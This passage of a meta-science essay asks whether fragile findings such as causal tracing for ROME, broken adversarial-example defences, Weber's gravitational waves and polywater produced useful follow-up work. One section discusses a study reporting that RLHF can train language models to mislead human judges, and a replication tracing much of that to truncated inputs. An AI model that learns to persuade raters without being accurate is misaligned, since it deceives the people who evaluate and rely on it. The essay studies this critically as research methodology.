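The effect, averaged over many facts, was largest in the early-to-middle layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed an editing method, ROME, to change the weights in one such layer. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, ROME at layer 6 achieved on average 99% of the largest possible rise in the probability of the new answer. This appeared to support the idea that tracing had located the facts.

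#### Testing the link one fact at a time

If that idea is right, editing a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, yet editing those layers still changed them.

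They also measured how much of the variation in success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. But ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from ROME's poor performance at the last layer, leaving little for the tracing effect to explain.

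They also tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. The tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The link was clearest in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, with the same noise in the prompt, but even there the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing success across layers, but only after averaging over all the facts, and averages can match when individual cases don't. Suppose tracing places one fact at layer 3 and another at layer 9, but both are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average traced location is also layer 6, so tracing appears to have found the right layer for editing, even though it was wrong about both facts.

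#### What survived and what didn't

ROME still edits facts, so its usefulness didn't depend on the reason for choosing its layer. CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built to evaluate edits, was later used by Hase and colleagues to test the claim behind the method. Hase and colleagues also think tracing showed that activations at the last word of the subject ("Needle" in the example) play a large part in how models recall facts. ROME works better on average when it targets that word.

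Researchers can no longer infer which layer to edit from where a fact appears, or infer from a successful edit that the fact was in that layer. Losing the second inference affects more research. Hase and colleagues cite a dozen studies that had tested a claim about location by intervening there and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed. Those claims may still be true, but the interventions are weaker evidence for them than they seemed.

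Relying on tracing probably did little harm to editing itself, since someone who had skipped it and tried the layers one by one would have settled on much the same part of the network. MEMIT, an editing method that also used tracing to choose layers, still worked, which complicates the view that extensions of a fragile finding are wasted.

Researchers still use activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, but they know more about its limits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists patching among the methods whose results depend on details of the experiment. It also describes a general problem that would explain the editing result. Large networks often have several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself, so disabling one may change nothing. Hase and colleagues had proposed a similar idea as a hypothesis, that many layers could store a fact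 and some happen to do so.

### Defences of image classifiers

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers have proposed many defences and usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change up to an agreed size. Because nobody can try every change, researchers search for changes that cause errors and count the images for which the search finds none.

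Reported robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, so a weak evaluation can make a defence look better than it is. If a search finds errors for 40 out of 100 images, the reported robust accuracy is 60%. If a better search finds errors for another 30, the figure drops to 30%, though the classifier hasn't changed.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) re-evaluated nine defences accepted at ICLR that year and defeated seven. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) re-examined thirteen more. Tramèr and colleagues mainly wanted to judge whether the original evaluations had been good enough, and they stress that the ideas behind some of the defences may still have merit. By then, several developers had followed expert advice and tried to tailor their tests to their own defence, but many of those defences still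 failed.

#### Rules and a leaderboard

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned the early failures into a set of rules. Researchers should state exactly which changes their defence is meant to withstand, since otherwise nobody can prove the claim wrong. They should assume that an adversary knows how the defence works. Above all, they should try as hard as they can to defeat it themselves. Testing only with existing attacks isn't enough, because their designers tuned them to earlier defences.

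Rules like these rely on people applying them to their own work. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) instead set up a public leaderboard whose maintainers evaluate the submitted models themselves. They run the same four tests on each model, flag results that look unreliable and record any outside evaluation that gives a lower score. They exclude three kinds of model on which standard tests often give misleading results. They acknowledge that this could bias the leaderboard against some good ideas, but they preferred trustworthy scores to a more complete list. They also share more than 80 of the models so that other researchers can test new evaluation methods on them.

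The leaderboard lets readers see progress. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, the best robust accuracy in 2021 was about 66.6%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% for the best model on the same test. Some of that improvement would no doubt have happened without a leaderboard, but it would have been harder to tell from the inflated claims.

Even this standard lacked an important baseline. Making a classifier robust usually makes it worse on ordinary images, and papers rarely report how well a normal classifier of the same design would do. Bunzel added this comparison for the leaderboard's models:

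| Test | Robust models | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gap to a normal model of similar design (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first limit on changes | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, second limit | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 |

All the figures are averages. For about half of the models, Bunzel could find no published score for a normal version of the same design and used the score of a closely related design instead. Without those models, the gaps are still 4.0 to 14.0 points. Someone deciding whether to deploy a robust classifier needs to know the gap as much as the robust accuracy, but the leaderboard had been running for more than five years before anyone compiled it across all the models.

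#### The same mistakes after the rules

Researchers repeated the mistakes even after the rules were published. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists seven accepted recommendations that the paper on a defence called Sabre had not followed. For example, the Sabre paper included no experiments with parts of the defence removed, and it gave a competing method's robust accuracy as 30% when the true figure was over 90%. Fixing one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence. Carlini and colleagues had published their advice five years earlier, so the field already knew about the problem, although Sabre's developers may not have known the rules.

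Later that year, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about another defence and described the problems with current evaluations as mainly methodological. It also notes that the idea behind the defence seems useful for other purposes, such as interpreting models and generating images. A failed defence can therefore be useful in ways unrelated to evaluation.

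*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes how some researchers misused a list of five warning signs that often accompany a misleading evaluation. They began to treat the absence of all five as proof that an evaluation was sound. Any of the signs is a reason to doubt a defence, but an evaluation can be misleading without showing any of them.

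Researchers can even use a check as an excuse for weak tests. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested some defences against an adversary who didn't know a defence was there, solely to show that the defences failed even under such easy conditions. Other researchers then cited that paper to justify testing their own defences against nothing stronger. Carlini and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner now regret not having been clearer, and they ask people to stop citing the paper for this purpose.

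A run of failures can also discourage good work. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images, is now the most widely studied type of defence. According to the 2024 evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", it came from revisiting ideas that others had tried and wrongly dismissed.

The waste was probably greater here than in the other two cases. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defences are incorrect. Croce and colleagues put the number of papers on the wider topic at more than 3,000. Many of these weren't about defences, and some of the rest were sound, so the total isn't a measure of waste. But if even a tenth proposed defences that failed, that would be 300 papers, and it's hard to believe the field needed that many to learn how to evaluate a defence.

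### What the useful follow-up had in common

Most of the follow-up work that lasted tested an assumption shared by many methods. Anyone with an explanation tool can run it on a random network, and a standard robustness evaluation works for hundreds of classifiers. Hase and colleagues' comparison applies wherever someone uses a fact's location to argue for the best place to edit it. Similarly, in the work on CCS, more outside users adopted random probes and planted distractors than improved versions of the method. MEMIT is the main exception among these three cases, since it extended a fragile claim and still worked. However, researchers could easily measure its success directly by checking whether the model gave the new answer, regardless of the theory behind the edit.

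The useful checks also came in a form that others could reuse, such as code, a dataset or a collection of models, but this didn't ensure that anyone would use them. Adebayo and colleagues designed their tests to be easy to run, but none of the dental studies tested faithfulness at all. RobustBench avoids part of this problem because its maintainers run the evaluation, so developers who submit a model can't skip it, although they can still choose not to submit one.

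These three cases can't show how often fragile findings are productive. All three are famous, and findings often become famous because of what followed. Suppose 10 out of 100 fragile findings were productive, and people remember 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 90. Two thirds of the remembered findings would then be productive, although the true share is one in ten. Athalye and colleagues' study is less exposed to this bias because they took their defences from one year's conference instead of choosing well-known failures. But it provides only a failure rate, seven out of nine, and nobody has worked out how many of those seven led to anything useful.

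## Citation studies and two episodes from other sciences

Citation studies are less biased towards famous cases because they start from a list, such as every retracted article in a medical database. Nobody seems to have used a citation study to count productive errors, but these studies show how researchers behave after a finding has failed.

### Retractions and the research around them

In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied how a retraction affects other people's work on the same topic. They started with 1,104 biomedical articles that authors or journals had withdrawn by the end of 2009. For each one, they used PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, to find the articles closest in subject, judged largely by keywords that professional indexers assign. They kept only articles that had appeared before the retraction and shared no author with the retracted article.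 As controls, they used the articles printed just before and just after each related article in the same journal issue.

They then compared how citations to the two groups changed. Suppose the related articles averaged 10 citations a year before the retraction and the controls averaged 8. If the controls then drop by a quarter, to 6, the related articles should drop to 7.5. If they drop to 7.07 instead, the retraction has reduced their citations by 5.7%, which was the average loss in the study. The retracted articles themselves lost 69%.

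The loss depended on whether anyone could still build on what the retracted article contained:

| Contents of the retracted article | Typical reasons for retraction | Number | Citations to related articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still sound | Plagiarism, duplicate publication | 202 | +4%, not clearly different from zero |
| In doubt | Failed replication, questions about validity | 289 | −8.7% |
| Unusable | Fake data, serious mistakes | 589 | −6.2% |

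The difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. For the unusable group, Azoulay and colleagues also counted new papers, comparing each field with the fields around neighbouring articles in the same journal. After a retraction, about 27% fewer new papers appeared than expected from the control fields. Recorded funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell by about 74%, but they counted a grant only if a later paper in the field acknowledged it, so fewer papers would have lowered this figure even if the agency had changed nothing.

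Azoulay and colleagues see suggestive evidence that some researchers leave a field after a retraction because they don't want to be associated with a tainted field, and not only because its results have collapsed. Within the unusable group, related articles lost 7.8% of their citations when the retracted authors had deceived people but none, on average, when they had made an honest mistake, even though an honest mistake can leave just as little to build on. Academics also cut their citations to related articles by about 5%, while company scientists, who presumably worry less about academic reputation, barely changed theirs. Azoulay and colleagues can't rule out that fraud is also a sign that there was nothing to find.

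The South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang's fraudulent stem-cell paper led researchers to pursue a false claim and then, after the retraction, to ignore useful ones. In 2005 Hwang's team claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and the journal Science retracted the paper within a year. Some researchers left the field, and others avoided everything the paper had proposed. In late 2007 a Harvard team showed that some of the paper's lesser claims were useful clues to other ways of making stem cells.

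The study measures only what happens after a retraction, not how much work researchers wasted before it or what the field would have looked like without the bad paper. A fall in citations could mean that researchers left a dead end or that they abandoned promising work. Related articles that had cited the retracted paper lost 14.8% of their citations, while older related articles that the retracted paper had cited gained 6.1%. This hints that some researchers who stayed in the field went back to the last solid result and started again from there.

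Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues (2016), in *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact*, found no such spillover in 2,659 retractions from all disciplines. For each retracted paper, they followed the earliest paper to cite it and the paper that shared the most references with it. The citing papers and their controls both had a median of 5 citations after the retraction. But a 6% loss on 5 citations is 0.3 of a citation, which would be easy to miss when comparing medians. They also found almost no effect on the popularity of topics, but these were as broad as "cancer" and "protein", whereas Azoulay and colleagues' unusable articles had about 60 related papers each. The two studies are probably compatible, with a small effect on work closely related to the retracted paper and none on more distant work.

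News of a retraction doesn't always reach the people citing the paper. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) reports that highly cited papers lose more of their citations after retraction, which fits a theory that the news spreads better when many people already care about the paper. *A quantitative and qualitative open citation analysis of retracted articles* (2021) reports no average fall in citations in the humanities, and only 2.25% of the citing works mentioned the retraction.

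### When a replication fails but the paper stays in print

Journals retract only about one paper in ten thousand, so most fragile findings stay in the literature without a notice. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science that three large projects had tried to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. The gap was about the same after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citing papers they checked acknowledged the failure or conflicting evidence.

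The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) pointed out in a blog post that a press release had misreported the 153 extra citations as "153 times more". He also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that one replication attempt and a statistical cut-off are a poor way to sort papers into replicable and non-replicable. A larger project has since shown how much the sorting depends on the measure used. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 49% of 164 papers replicated by the usual test of statistical significance, but the share ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 measures.

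The claim that papers that fail to replicate get more citations is also shaky. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, re-analysed the released data and found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. Raff couldn't work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had arrived at 80 papers, so the re-analysis used 139. The extra 59 are probably psychology papers, because the original analysis included all 18 economics papers and all 21 from Nature and Science, but only 41 of the 100 psychology papers. Those 41 were the ones for which experts had bet on the outcome of the replication. Including all 100 brings the total to 139.

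Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say their result holds when they add nearly all of those papers, but they also report that the gap in psychology alone is small and not significant. Raff also objects that citation counts vary far more than their statistical model assumes. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy calculated the uncertainty of their main estimate in a way that allows for this, which weakens the objection. Still, a result that depends this much on the sample and the model doesn't support a general rule that weak findings attract more attention. The 12% figure doesn't depend on this dispute.

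In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper's citations after the failure with what its own earlier trend predicted, rather than with other papers' citations. The average fell from 24.1 to 20.8 per year, a drop of 14%, and the effect grew over time. Part of the drop may have had another cause, such as psychologists' rising standards, which would have reduced citations to the same papers in the same years.

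Economists seem to react even less. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) followed 56 critical comments that the American Economic Review published on its own papers between 2010 and 2020. After a comment appeared, the original paper got an average of 74 citations a year and the comment 7. Ankel-Peters and colleagues saw no decline in citations to the originals, even where the comment raised serious problems, though they relied on graphs rather than a statistical test. In their survey, critics and original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood.

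Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 critical letters in leading journals. They found no evidence that a letter affected citations to the paper it criticized. However, the researchers who cited the letters mostly worked on closely related topics, while people in more distant fields overlooked them. That makes the persistence of citations somewhat less worrying. A specialist who plans a year of experiments around a finding has more time to lose than someone who mentions it in an introduction, and is also more likely to have seen the criticism.

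### What citations can't show about follow-up

A citation count weighs an extension, a check and a passing mention equally. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists cite work mainly because it helps persuade readers, rather than because it is valid. Citations measure interest better than validity, and *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* uses them to measure interest in its simulations, after confirming that they don't predict whether a finding will replicate.

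Serra-Garcia and Gneezy came closest to measuring the value of the follow-up work itself. They counted citations to 20,252 papers that had cited the 80 originals. Papers that cited a failed finding averaged 25.6 citations, and papers that cited a successful one averaged 23.7, a difference small enough to be chance. If citations measure usefulness, follow-up to failed findings was as useful as follow-up to successful ones. But researchers who build on the same mistake also cite each other, so papers in a dead end can collect many citations if enough people work on it.

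Falling citations are just as ambiguous. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) defines the harm done by retracted papers as the shortfall of observed citations from expected ones. This shortfall can grow when a researcher correctly gives up on a hopeless topic, but it doesn't include the three years another researcher wastes on that topic while publishing well-cited papers. No citation study so far has estimated the effort wasted when a finding misdirects researchers in this way.

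These findings apply only loosely to AI safety. Computer science had the 21st-highest retraction rate of 22 fields in Shuai and colleagues' data, and nobody retracted the CCS paper, so the failed replications and critical comments are closer parallels than the retractions. Machine learning may also reward sound work more than psychology does. Raff found that reproducible machine-learning papers got more citations, though in a set of papers chosen largely for personal interest. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports an advantage of about 30% in that field, which also relies on shared models. Citation databases would also miss much of the checking in AI safety because it appears in forum posts, as Roger's random-probe test of CCS and Marks's work on XORs did.

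### Weber's gravitational waves

Histories of single episodes cover what citation counts leave out, such as what people built and did next. In June 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the tiny stretching and squeezing of space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. Weber's detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne. A passing wave should make a cylinder vibrate very faintly, and crystals attached to its surface turned any vibration into an electrical signal.

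Heat, traffic and electrical faults also make a bar ring, so Weber used two, one in Maryland and one near Chicago, and looked for moments when both responded. Suppose each bar gives 100 false alarms a day and two alarms count as simultaneous if they fall within a one-second window. The expected number of chance matches is

100 × 100 × 1 / 86,400 ≈ 0.12 per day

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is about one every nine days, instead of 100 a day from a single bar. To measure the chance rate directly, Weber shifted one recording in time against the other and counted again. No real wave could line up after the shift, so any matches that remained had to be accidents. Weber reported more matches without the shift than with it.

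Theorists objected that waves this strong would require the galaxy to turn mass into energy far faster than it could have sustained for most of its life. Groups at Bell Labs, IBM, Munich, Glasgow, Moscow and elsewhere built detectors, and none confirmed the claim. Critics also found errors in the analysis. In one case Weber reported more matches between his detector and another group's than chance would produce, but someone had confused two time zones, and the recordings were about four hours apart. By the mid-1970s almost nobody but Weber believed the result.

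On 14 September 2015, the two detectors of LIGO, an American observatory, recorded a gravitational wave from two merging black holes. The strength of a wave is the fraction by which it changes a length:

h = ΔL / L

This wave had a peak h of about 10⁻²¹, which changes a length of 4 kilometres by roughly one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Weber's bars could detect an h of around 10⁻¹⁶ at best, so the wave was about 100,000 times too weak for them.

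### How much LIGO owed to Weber

LIGO uses interferometers instead of bars. An interferometer splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two long arms at right angles, and recombines them to detect whether one arm has changed length relative to the other. The Soviet physicists Mikhail Gertsenshtein and Vladislav Pustovoit proposed looking for gravitational waves this way in 1962, so the idea didn't depend on Weber's claim.

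Many of the people did come to the field through Weber, though. Robert Forward, who built the first working prototype in the early 1970s, had helped Weber build the first bar as a student. Rainer Weiss, who later co-founded LIGO, was teaching a course on gravity at MIT in the late 1960s when students asked about Weber's experiments. Weiss found the bars hard to explain and came up with a simpler scheme using light. In a 1972 report, Weiss worked through the main sources of noise in such an instrument, and LIGO's design grew out of that report.

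These two debts are to Weber's research programme, which was well known before 1969, and they might have existed even if Weber had never claimed a detection. The groups that tried to check the claim are better evidence that the error itself was productive. Ronald Drever in Glasgow and Heinz Billing's group in Munich both built bar detectors, found nothing, and moved on to interferometers within a few years. Drever later co-founded LIGO, and the Munich group used its prototypes to solve several of the practical problems with stray light and unstable lasers.

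LIGO's scientists also used Weber's method of estimating the rate of chance matches, which was to shift one detector's record in time against the other's. Repeated shifts turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of about 608,000 years of background, and the 2015 signal was stronger than any of the accidental matches. Particle physicists had relied on coincidences since the 1920s, and Weber brought the technique into the search for gravitational waves. Attempts to improve the bars also led physicists to study how quantum mechanics limits a measurement. That work helped lead to the specially treated laser light that LIGO now uses to reduce noise.

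Direct extensions of Weber's instrument did less well. Research groups in several countries ran bars cooled to near absolute zero for decades, and none made a confirmed detection. Gravitational waves would also have attracted physicists without Weber. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of stars whose orbit turned out to be shrinking at the rate Einstein's theory predicts if they give off such waves. Weber's false claim therefore probably just sped up the formation of the field, perhaps by several years. The follow-up work was still arguably productive, because experimental groups that know how to control noise take a long time to build.

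### Polywater

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, working in the Soviet town of Kostroma, noticed that water condensed in very thin glass tubes behaved strangely. Boris Deryagin, a leading surface chemist in Moscow, took over the research and reported a liquid that was denser and far thicker than ordinary water, boiled at a much higher temperature and froze at a lower one. Western scientists paid little attention until 1969, when Ellis Lippincott and colleagues published spectra in Science that seemed to match no known substance. They proposed that the water molecules had joined into a polymer, which they called polywater.

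Hundreds of papers followed, many of them describing polywater's properties or proposing structures for it. One letter in Nature warned that it might convert the world's water into more of itself. The samples were so small that they were hard to analyze by ordinary chemical methods. In March 1970, nine months after Lippincott's paper, Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto at Bell Labs reported that their samples were full of impurities such as sodium and chloride. Rousseau later showed that the infrared spectrum of human sweat looked much like that of polywater. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that the strange properties came from impurities.

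The polywater episode was a memorable warning about contamination, but chemists already knew that water dissolves material from glass. It also produced little lasting theory. Leland Allen and Peter Kollman published a theory in 1970 of how polywater might hold together, then argued in 1971, because of better calculations, that it couldn't exist.

### What separated the two

The speed of checking doesn't explain the difference. Both claims reached a wide audience in 1969. Chemists had strong evidence against polywater within a year, whereas physicists needed about five to settle the argument over Weber. Faster checking limited the number of people who wasted time on polywater, but it didn't give them any results they could use later.

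Having a real phenomenon to look for mattered more. Physicists had a theory that predicted gravitational waves, so when a bar detected nothing, they could conclude that any waves reaching Earth were too weak for it to register and that the next team needed a more sensitive instrument. When chemists found that a clean sample of water behaved like ordinary water, they learned only that there was nothing to look for.

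The instruments also mattered. Nobody could check Weber's claim without building a detector, and what each team learned about vibration, electronics and chance matches was useful for the next detector. Chemists, by contrast, checked polywater with spectrometers they already had. But this advantage largely depends on the first, because most of what the bar builders learned would have had far fewer uses if gravitational waves didn't exist.

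Two episodes picked for their contrast can only suggest criteria for judging other cases, and CCS partly resembles each of them. Labelled probes suggest that models carry information about truth that they don't always output, so the target is probably real, though nobody knows whether a method without labels can single it out. The tests that CCS's critics left behind are quick to build, while the detectors took years, so the field could have recreated the tests more easily. CCS is also only four years old. By 1973, four years after Weber's announcement, polywater had been discredited, while the work that led to LIGO consisted of little more than Weiss's report, Forward's small prototype and several bars that had detected nothing.

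## How to tell productive from wasted follow-up

Fifty years later, it's fairly easy to see that the work on Weber's claim produced more lasting results than the work on polywater. It's harder to say whether those results justified the effort. Nobody has done that calculation for either episode, and although it is simple, most of its inputs would be guesses.

### Adding up gains and costs

The net value of the follow-up to a fragile finding is

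net value = Σ v(1 − q) − cost

The sum covers everything the follow-up produced. For each product, v is its value and q is the chance that researchers would have had it just as soon without the finding. The cost is the value of the work that the follow-up displaced. Both value and cost are measured in months of one person's work on the best alternative project, so a test set with a v of 12 is worth a year of that work.

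In this invented example, a fragile finding led to three useful products:

| Product | v | q | v(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 12 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Baseline | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Negative result | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 22 | | 7.4 |

The products are worth 22 person-months, but only 7.4 of those can be credited to the finding. If the follow-up took more than that, it lost value overall. This assumes that everyone involved would otherwise have worked on the best alternative. If their other work would have been half as valuable as that, each month of follow-up would displace half as much value, and the follow-up could take 14.8 person-months before losing value overall.

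Whether the follow-up counts as productive depends heavily on q. Suppose it took 6 months, for a net gain of 1.4. If the q of the test set is 0.85 instead of 0.7, the gain becomes a loss of 0.4, and few people could tell those two probabilities apart. If all three values of q are too high or too low by up to 0.2, the break-even point could be anywhere from 3.0 to 11.8 months.

Many products would have appeared later without the finding. Suppose the test set stays useful for four years and provides 3 units of value a year, but another group would have built the same thing a year later. The finding then contributed one year of use, or 3 units, not 12. Some products have a negative v, such as a tool that leads users to trust a faulty detector. Leaving them out makes the follow-up look better than it was.

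For CCS, the calculation isn't possible yet, because nobody measured the time people spent on it and the q values are uncertain.

### How the thesis can become impossible to refute

Someone who wants to defend a fragile finding can set every q to zero, which raises the total in the example from 7.4 to 22. They can also add the skills people learned, the code they wrote and the warning to others, until every error counts as productive. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake and rule out productive errors entirely by setting every q to 1, on the grounds that somebody would have had the idea eventually.

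One safeguard is to settle the list of products and their q values before anyone estimates the cost. Another is to count only products that people outside the original group used within a fixed period, such as three years. A third is to apply the same rules to follow-up work on some sound findings. People learn skills on those projects too, so skills can't be a special benefit of working on an error.

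A funder also needs to distinguish how often errors are productive from how much they produce on average. Suppose the follow-up to nine fragile findings loses 5 person-months each, and the follow-up to a tenth gains 60. The average is a gain of 1.5 person-months per finding, so following up on all ten was worthwhile even though only one was productive. The thesis that fragile findings *often* lead to valuable work would be false here, but discouraging follow-up would still have been a mistake.

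### Signs that are visible at the time

Nobody knows v or q when a project starts, but some features of the project give a rough idea of whether it will leave anything useful. A recent case shows both their value and their limits. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training models on human ratings, and reported that it can make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend this result and ended up checking it, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

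Re-running the original code on questions about long stories reproduced the reported pattern, in which the model's ratings rose during training while its accuracy slipped. But the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code had cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward model that rated the answers received none of the story.

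Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original study it had stayed around 50%. They attribute the misleading behaviour entirely to the missing text, but their control experiment contradicts this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the ratings no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop that. They also tested only one of the paper's set-ups and didn't repeat its study with human judges. The original team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges often can't read everything.

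#### A baseline that could sink the claim

Follow-up is more likely to be useful if it includes a comparison that could disprove the claim. In this case, a good one would have been to count how many of the questions were answerable from the shortened stories. That takes little work, and the result is useful to anyone who trains a model on the same data.

But a baseline tests only the explanations somebody thought of, and the ICM team didn't think of random labels. A team can also choose a baseline it already knows it can beat. A funder can guard against this by asking the team to write down, before the experiment, what baseline score would make it give up the claim.

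#### Output that people would use even if the claim were false

A dataset with matched answer lengths passes this test, and a faster version of a method that doesn't work fails it. But the test is biased towards safe projects. Suppose an extension is worth 20 units if the claim is true and nothing if it's false, while a check is worth 5 either way. The extension has the higher expected value if the claim is more than 25% likely to be true. Someone who funded only projects that would be useful even if the claim were false would turn down many projects worth funding. People can often do the check first and then decide on the extension, which is usually better than choosing between them.

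People also tend to overrate how useful their own by-products are. Saying that others *could* use a piece of code is much easier than naming a group that would.

#### A check or an extension

Among the products that clearly drew on CCS, the ones outsiders adopted came from checks. But a project's initial label is a weak guide, since Chandna and colleagues' work began as an extension. It became a check because they reproduced the original result before building on it, then looked at individual answers as well as averages.

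Checks can also give the wrong answer. Chandna and colleagues' first re-run "passed" because it used the same code with the same flaws, and stopping there would have increased people's confidence in the result. Sound results can fail a check too. One safety researcher has warned that replicators may confuse misleading papers with fiddly ones, whose results are sound but depend on details that the authors didn't write down. However, a result that needs unwritten details is often weaker than the paper suggests. In computer security, for example, many papers claimed better ways of finding bugs by feeding programs random inputs, but their results depended on the random seed and on how the authors counted bugs.

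#### A negative result that others can read

A failed experiment saves nobody else any time if only the team that ran it knows about it. The researcher who proposed quick checks of safety papers reported that a popular one was mostly false, but declined to name it. Explaining the problem fairly in public would have taken about ten more hours. Withholding the name was considerate towards the authors, but it did not help anyone planning to build on the paper, and one reader complained that without examples the post was indistinguishable from noise.

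Selective publication can make a false claim look well supported. Suppose 100 teams test a false claim and 5 get a positive result by chance. If all 5 publish but only 5 of the other 95 do, readers see 5 results in favour and 5 against.

Publication is also an imperfect sign of productive follow-up. It comes late, so at the start a funder can only ask the team to commit to publishing whatever it finds. Chandna and colleagues held their results back for months after contacting the original authors, partly because they couldn't afford all the experiments they wanted. A published negative result may also be wrong.

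### What an early check costs

The same researcher's estimate of 10 to 25 hours covers setting up a paper's code and getting a sense of how solid the findings are, but not writing up the results, corresponding with the authors or checking facts. Someone who had worked on checking the 2025 paper replied that their check took far longer. Each of their corrected training runs needed eight high-end chips for about three days, or 576 chip-hours, and they often waited days for access to the chips.

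Even so, the case for checking early is strong. A check is worth doing if

p × M > c

where p is the chance that it exposes a flaw and stops people from building on the finding, M is the number of person-months this saves and c is the cost of the check. At 160 working hours a month, 25 hours is about 0.16 months. If a flawed finding would misdirect one person for a year, the check pays for itself as long as p is above 1.3%. A check that takes three months needs a p above 25%, which is reasonable for a surprising result but not for every paper.

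The selection criteria in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* fit this formula well. They favour papers that other research depends on (large M) and papers that seem unlikely to replicate (large p), and they account for the time and money required. Finishing a replication within a few weeks of a paper's release helps because most of the follow-up hasn't happened yet, though *Principles* also warns against lowering standards to be fast.

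AI is making some of these checks easier. In the comments under *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum post about the same check, one reader described asking Claude Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original code. It found the shortened inputs and a few other possible bugs, which the reader hadn't verified. The reader already knew the code had a problem, which makes this weaker evidence that AI makes checking easier. Finding a flaw in a paper that nobody suspects is harder, since the model may also report many harmless oddities that somebody has to rule out.

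### Keeping rival approaches alive

Low-effort checks carry the risk that a field will abandon a good approach after one misleading result. In 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman published models of how this can happen. In these models, a group of scientists chooses between two methods with nearly equal success rates, such as 50% and 49.9%. In each round, every scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with. Nobody tries a method they think is worse, so if everyone drops the better one, no new evidence about it appears.

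In the 2010 version, a scientist's belief about a method consists of two numbers, a and b, and the estimated success rate is a/(a + b). After s successes in n attempts, the estimate becomes

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Suppose the first method works 80% of the time and the second 75%. A scientist who starts with a = 1 and b = 3 for the first method and a = 3 and b = 1 for the second expects success rates of 25% and 75%. The scientist uses the second method, finds that it works about as well as expected, and never learns that the first is better.

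Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist sees only the results of two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often, because one unlucky batch of results could turn everyone away from the better method at the same time. Scientists are more stubborn when a and b start out larger. Eight successes in 12 attempts raise the estimate from 50% to 60% when both are 4, but only to 52% when both are 40. Fully connected groups of very stubborn scientists did well, but many groups that were both very stubborn and poorly connected still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. Groups did best when their disagreement lasted for a while and then ended.

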